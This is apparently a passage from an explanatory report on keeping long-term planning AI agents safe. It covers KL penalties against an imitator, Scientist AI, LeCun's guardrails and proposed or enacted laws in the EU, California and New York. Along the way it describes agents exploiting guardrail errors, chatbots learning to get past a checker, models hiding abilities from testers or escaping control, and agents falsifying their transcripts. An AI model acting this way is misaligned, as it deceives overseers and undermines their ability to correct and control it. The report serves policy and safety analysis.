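### Staying close to what a person would do

A system that only imitates people has no goal of its own to advance by manipulation, though it may copy manipulation by the people it imitates. Its main cost is that it can't do much better than they do. Developers therefore often compromise by training an imitative language model further with reward, while penalising it for drifting too far from the original. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

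KL = E[ln(π / β)],

where π is the probability that the new agent gives to what it does, β is the probability that the original imitator gave it, and the average is over the new agent's behaviour.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), by Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell, shows how this can fail with a capable agent. The imitator is trained only on examples of human behaviour, so its predictions of what a person would do in an unfamiliar situation are uncertain. A careful Bayesian imitator assigns some probability to many possibilities, including strange ones.

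Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trusted person would do something harmful with a probability of only 0.001 at each step. If the agent were compared with the actual person, doing it 1,000 times in a row would incur a penalty of 1,000 × ln 1,000, or about 6,900. But suppose the agent is compared with an imitator that assigns a probability of one in a million to the person doing it every time in this new situation. The imitator's probability for the whole sequence is then at least one in a million, so the total penalty is at most ln 1,000,000, or about 14, however long the behaviour continues. An agent with a long horizon can accept that limited penalty and keep benefiting from the behaviour indefinitely.

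The proof concerns idealised imitators, and according to the paper, current systems are too weak to show exactly this failure. The paper also reports an experiment that trained a language model with reward under such a penalty and found evidence that the problem is plausibly relevant in practice.

One proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which considers every reasonably plausible model of a trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns to it. If three models give an action probabilities of 20%, 5% and one in a million, the imitator uses one in a million. This extends the ordinary penalty, which discourages actions the imitator knows the person would never take, to actions the person might never take. With enough pessimism, the constraint is provably at least as strict as comparing the agent with the trusted person directly. However, the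 plausible models may disagree so much that no action is acceptable and the agent has to ask a human for help. That could happen often in the unfamiliar situations where people would most like AI to help.

### Predicting without a goal

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio proposed Scientist AI, a design meant to be intelligent without being an agent. It would form theories about the world, estimate how likely each is to be true, and use them to answer questions. LawZero, the non-profit he founded to develop it, launched in June 2025 (Booth, 2025, *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*). LawZero bases the design on the idea that a system can understand the world, however deeply, without having preferences about how it turns out.

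Scientist AI should state what is probably true instead of what a person would say. If a thousand websites claim that a pill cures baldness, a text imitator may repeat the claim, while Scientist AI should treat the websites as evidence that people make the claim, then estimate whether the pill works. Bengio told the 80,000 Hours podcast that this kind of honesty would be enough for safety, and that developers could achieve it partly by changing the training objective.

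In July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* announced a paper by Bengio's team that makes a mathematical case for the safety of a "disinterested" predictor. This is progress on the theory, but a proof applies only to systems that meet its assumptions, and developers would still have to show that a large trained network meets them.

Predictions can influence people even if the predictor has no wish to influence them. Suppose a public forecast that a bank has a 10% chance of failing leaves depositors calm, and the chance really is 10%. A forecast of 99% would start a panic and make the chance 99%. Both forecasts are accurate, but the second is more precise. If p is the probability of failure, the average squared error of a correct forecast is

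p(1 − p),

which is 0.09 for the calm forecast and about 0.01 for the alarming one. A training process that scored published forecasts by their accuracy would therefore favour the one that ruins the bank.

The researcher Stuart Armstrong has suggested scoring a predictor only when nobody reads its answer. An unread forecast about a bank can't affect the bank, so the predictor has no incentive to start a panic. Like path-specific objectives, this avoids rewarding the predictor for its effect on people. But the predictor learns to forecast what would happen if nobody read its answer, so the forecast may be wrong once people act on it. An honest forecast can also still cause a panic as a side effect.

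People could also turn the predictor into an agent. Because Scientist AI would predict people well, a short program could use it as the human model in the kind of search for convincing messages that Critch and Krueger warned about. Bengio also proposes using the predictor as a safeguard that estimates whether another AI's action would cause harm and blocks it if the risk is too high. This would let people have useful agents, but those agents might again learn to get past their checker. Williams's team trained chatbots that learned to get past GPT-4o-mini, although a checker with better judgement would be harder to fool, especially if developers didn't train the agent against it.

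### Fixed guardrails around a planner

LeCun's proposal would take nothing away. In a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he described an agent that uses a learned world model to predict the results of possible plans and chooses the plan with the lowest cost. He has since called this approach "objective-driven AI". Engineers would write some of the costs by hand and make them unchangeable, so the agent would minimise

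task cost + guardrail costs.

LeCun argues that an agent with guardrails would be easier to control than a language model, because it would check each plan against them before acting, whereas training only makes a language model less likely to misbehave. For example, a household robot might have a guardrail against moving its arm quickly when it is holding a knife and someone is nearby. The agent would also have a critic, a learned component that estimates costs beyond the period the agent simulates, which would lengthen its planning horizon.

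Sadigh's simulated car already worked much like this, and its penalty for collisions didn't always prevent them.

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to pursue the idea at a new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. In March 2026 the company announced that it had raised about $1 billion to develop world models. The money will pay for a test of whether his world models can support useful planning, but the investment is not evidence about whether the guardrails would work.

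Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2023 essay that LeCun's design has an unsolved alignment problem, because nobody knows how to write fixed objectives that would make a capable agent treat people well. This is hardest for manipulation. A robot can measure the distance between a knife and a person, but no sensor detects manipulation, and researchers still disagree about whether it has to be covert. A guardrail against changing people's beliefs would stop the agent from answering questions, and one against making people unhappy would encourage flattery.

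A planner also searches for plans that score well, so it tends to find a guardrail's mistakes. Suppose a guardrail wrongly accepts one harmful plan in 10,000. If its errors are independent, an agent that considers 10,000 harmful plans has a 63% chance of finding at least one that the guardrail accepts. If harmful plans do the task with fewer resources, the agent will choose one that gets through. Guardrails therefore have to be more reliable for agents that are better at planning.

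LeCun expects engineers to improve guardrails through experience, as they did with jet engines. That seems reasonable for household robots, because people can see and correct their failures. It is less reassuring for an agent that models how people will respond, because it may persuade them that nothing has gone wrong.

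## Should the law restrict such agents?

Cohen, Bengio and their co-authors think governments should ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents (LTPAs) until someone knows how to make them safe. No law in Europe, California or New York restricts an AI system because it plans far ahead or models people. Existing laws there mostly let developers build what they like, but require them to assess risks, publish their precautions and report serious incidents.

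### A ban on building

Cohen and colleagues want lawmakers to act before a dangerous agent exists, because they think testing a finished one would be unreliable or unsafe. Besides the ban, they propose mandatory reporting and "stringent controls" on the resources needed to build such an agent.

A regulator can't directly measure whether an agent could escape human control, so Cohen's team proposes using indirect measures. Experts would list the capabilities an escape requires and estimate the resources needed to produce them. An LTPA would count as "dangerously capable" if its developers used enough resources that it might have those capabilities, even if nobody had seen it use them. The team doesn't say how much is enough, and the only specific measure it suggests is training compute, the number of calculations used to train a system.

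Such a ban would also stop harmless projects. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that this is unavoidable, because nobody knows in advance which agents are harmless. To reduce the number of harmless projects affected, he would exempt systems trained with too little computation to be dangerous and systems that do little more than imitate people. He would also relax the ban as researchers learned to tell safe agents from unsafe ones, but he would impose it without waiting for that research.

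### Counting unsupervised actions

Osogami, a researcher at IBM in Tokyo, proposed judging agents by the length of their autonomous action sequences in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025). He shares Cohen's worry about extinction but thinks training compute is too weak a proxy, because agents increasingly gain ability from the computation they do while running.

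A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of a model's parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, this gives

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵.

The smallest Llama 3.1 model, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on a similar amount of data, took only about 7 × 10²³ operations to train. Yet it often beat GPT-4o once Wang's team attached a planner, which added nothing to its training compute.

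Osogami argues that counting run-time computation as well would not solve the problem. Researchers know less about how an agent's ability grows with run-time computation, and many people can run the same agent in parallel. An agent can also save the results of one run for the next, or learn from a slow search so that it later finds the answer quickly.

One proposal would limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without supervision. Developers would exclude actions that are dangerous on their own, such as launching a nuclear weapon. A regulator would then allow sequences of T actions once there was good evidence that sequences of T − 1 carried very low risk. When the agent reached the limit, it would have to stop or consult a person. Developers would submit a list of permitted actions, the proposed limit and their safety evidence. They might count only actions that affect the outside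 world, so that a long internal calculation would not use up the allowance.

Evidence that such an agent is safe would have to be extraordinarily strong. If 10,000 independent trials produce no disaster, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a million runs a year could still include about 300 disasters. This calculation also assumes that the agent will keep behaving as it did in the trials, but Osogami warns that an agent might act harmlessly until some date after people have deployed it.

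A limit on unsupervised actions also doesn't limit the planning horizon, because an agent could spread one plan over many approved sequences. But it would give people regular chances to notice a harmful plan. Suppose such a plan needs 1,000 actions and the limit is 100, so a person checks the work nine times before the plan is complete. If each check independently has a 10% chance of exposing the plan, the chance that at least one does is about 61%. That chance would be lower if the agent could gradually win the checker's trust, which a planner with a good model of humans might try to do.

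### Manipulation and loss of control in European law

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" if these aim to materially distort people's behavior or have that effect. The technique must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. All these conditions must be met, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

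The ban may cover some systems whose developers never meant them to distort anyone's behaviour, because a distorting effect can be enough. It might apply to a commercial chatbot that had learned to encourage its users' addictions, as one trained by Williams's team did with simulated users. But the ban covers selling, deploying and using a system, not building one. Slow influence would also be hard to prosecute, since it can happen without any single message noticeably impairing anyone's judgement.

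The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is more relevant to long-term planning agents. Developers of the most capable models can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Bengio, who co-wrote the proposal for a ban, chaired one of the working groups credited on its safety chapter.

The code requires signatories to always assess four risks, two of which are relevant to these agents. It defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It defines harmful manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", whether aimed at large numbers of people or at "high-stakes decision-makers". The definition of manipulation therefore covers an agent that needs to influence only a few officials.

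The code also lists 14 capabilities that can be sources of risk. One is "long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising", and others include manipulating people, recognising an evaluation and evading oversight. However, the code does not automatically restrict a model that has any of these capabilities. The developer judges whether the resulting risks are acceptable, and if they aren't, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again. The developer also writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, though it must justify them and show them to the EU's AI Office.

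The code's rules on testing are fairly demanding. Testers must minimise the risk that the model deceives them, for example by hiding its abilities. They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and the suggested minimum for most evaluations is 20 business days. Outside evaluators must usually take part. These rules should expose more problems in today's systems, but they depend on a good enough test, and Cohen's team denies that one exists for the most capable LTPAs.

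### California and New York

The California Legislature's SB 53 (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The largest Llama 3.1 model falls between the two thresholds.

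SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to at least $1 billion in damage, in one of several ways, including by evading the control of its developer or user. Large developers must publish a framework for managing such risks, and it must cover models that circumvent oversight during internal use. Covering internal use matters because an agent might try to escape before its release.

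Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk, according to JD Supra. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists "loss of control of a Frontier Model causing death or bodily injury" among the incidents. The attack on Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so it would not have met that condition. California's definition also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

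New York at first came closer to a ban. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, repealed that version and replaced it with one focused on transparency and reporting. The governor signed the replacement in March 2026.

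Some developers' own safety policies mention loss of control. SB 53 gives such promises legal force once a company includes them in its published framework, so a commitment to limit long-running agents could become binding. But this does little to restrict a company that promises nothing specific about such agents. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) also objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. The state would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

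| Rule | What brings a system under it | What it requires | Role of the planning horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's proposed ban | Long-term design and enough resources to be dangerous | Not building it | Defines the class |
| Osogami's proposal | Taking actions without supervision | Stopping or consulting a person at a set limit | Indirect |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Harmful manipulative techniques | Not selling, deploying or using it | None |
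| EU code of practice | High-impact capabilities, if the developer signs | Assessing and reducing risks | One of 14 listed capabilities |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Mainly the scale of the model and its developer | Publishing precautions and reporting incidents | None |

None of these rules, including the two proposals, depends on whether a system contains a model of people. Governments could fill part of this gap without banning anything by requiring developers to report over what period training rewards an agent and whether they train it against simulated human reactions. Developers know both facts, and regulators could use the reports to decide which projects to examine, although the reports would not reveal a planning horizon or human model that emerged unintentionally.

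### Can a statute define the class?

Courts can apply a ban only if they can tell which agents it covers, and the boundary of this class is unclear. Even the term "loss of control" lacks a shared, usable definition, according to Apollo Research, although it already appears in laws and company policies.

Developers could also redesign their systems to fall outside the legal definition, for instance by having a far-sighted supervisor reward short-sighted worker programs. MONA uses almost the same design, so a sensible law would have to forbid dangerous versions of this arrangement while still allowing MONA. To tell them apart, an inspector would need to know whether the supervisor's estimates came from independent judgement or from the results of earlier plans. This might not be clear from the finished program, which is a good argument for reporting duties.

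Cohen argues that governments can't safely wait for a precise boundary. This is a reasonable defence of a high threshold that stops only a few extreme projects, but a weaker one of a low threshold that would also stop many useful agents.

### What would a ban cost?

Long-horizon agents might speed up medical research or manage infrastructure better than people do, and a ban would delay those benefits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they would make each year 5% better and a ban delays them by ten years. The delay then costs the equivalent of half a year of ordinary life. If a catastrophe would destroy the next N years, the ban is worthwhile when it reduces the probability of catastrophe by more than

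0.5 / N.

That is one percentage point for someone who counts only the next 50 years, and 0.05 of a percentage point for someone who counts the next thousand. People who agree about the technology can disagree about the ban because they weigh the distant future differently.

Cohen's ban would keep some benefits because it would still allow imitators, myopic agents and weaker planners. Osogami accepts that his own proposal would slow the growth of autonomy and says this is intentional.

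A ban might also be hard to end, because researchers would have to learn how to make capable LTPAs safe without building one. They could develop theory and study weaker agents, but by Cohen's own argument, results from weaker agents may not carry over to capable ones. The ban could last much longer than its supporters intend unless the theory improves a great deal.

### Enforcement across borders

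A national ban might simply move the work abroad. Cohen suggests treaties under which countries would adopt similar rules and verify one another's compliance, with export controls on hardware where diplomacy seems likely to fail. Existing rules are far from this kind of coordination. The EU code binds only companies that sign it, and Meta refused to in 2025. Pozza, Scott and White point out that New York's separate standard is already in tension with the Trump administration's wish for a single federal law.

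A ban could reduce the risk even if some groups ignored it. Suppose five groups each have an independent 10% chance of building an agent that escapes control. The chance that at least one does is 41%. If a ban stops three of the groups, that chance falls to 19%. The benefit would be smaller if the groups that ignored the ban were the most careless.

Controls on hardware suit large training projects best, since these need many specialised chips in one place. They work less well if someone can make a modest model dangerous by adding a planner later. Osogami suggests that an agent could count its own actions and shut itself down at a set limit, with legal penalties for companies that evade the rules. But the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified some of their transcripts, so the count should come from a separate system that the agent can't alter.

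### Acting on uncertain evidence

The House of Lords Library notes that experts disagree about when, if ever, AI systems that actively undermine human control will become a significant risk. It may seem unreasonable to ban a technology because of a danger that nobody has fully observed.

Cohen complains that many academics dismiss the argument as speculation, or say they worry more about something else, without identifying a false step. This complaint is reasonable, since concern about one risk is no evidence against another. But several of Cohen's assumptions are judgements about what is likely, so the argument may be too uncertain to justify a ban even if nobody can identify a false step.

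His better reply is that waiting may not produce the missing evidence. If a capable agent behaves well whenever it recognises a test, the first clear proof of danger could be an escape. Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* adds that a system that keeps learning after release may change so much that the original tests no longer apply. Under the EU code, precaution also matters where scientific data do not yet allow a full assessment.

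Precaution alone doesn't determine how strict a rule should be, because almost any new technology has some danger that nobody can rule out. Reporting duties and outside scrutiny are much less burdensome than a ban and would be useful even if Cohen were wrong. Cohen supports more transparency about safety tests as an interim step, and he accepts that academics may need to consider the question more carefully before a sufficient law can pass.
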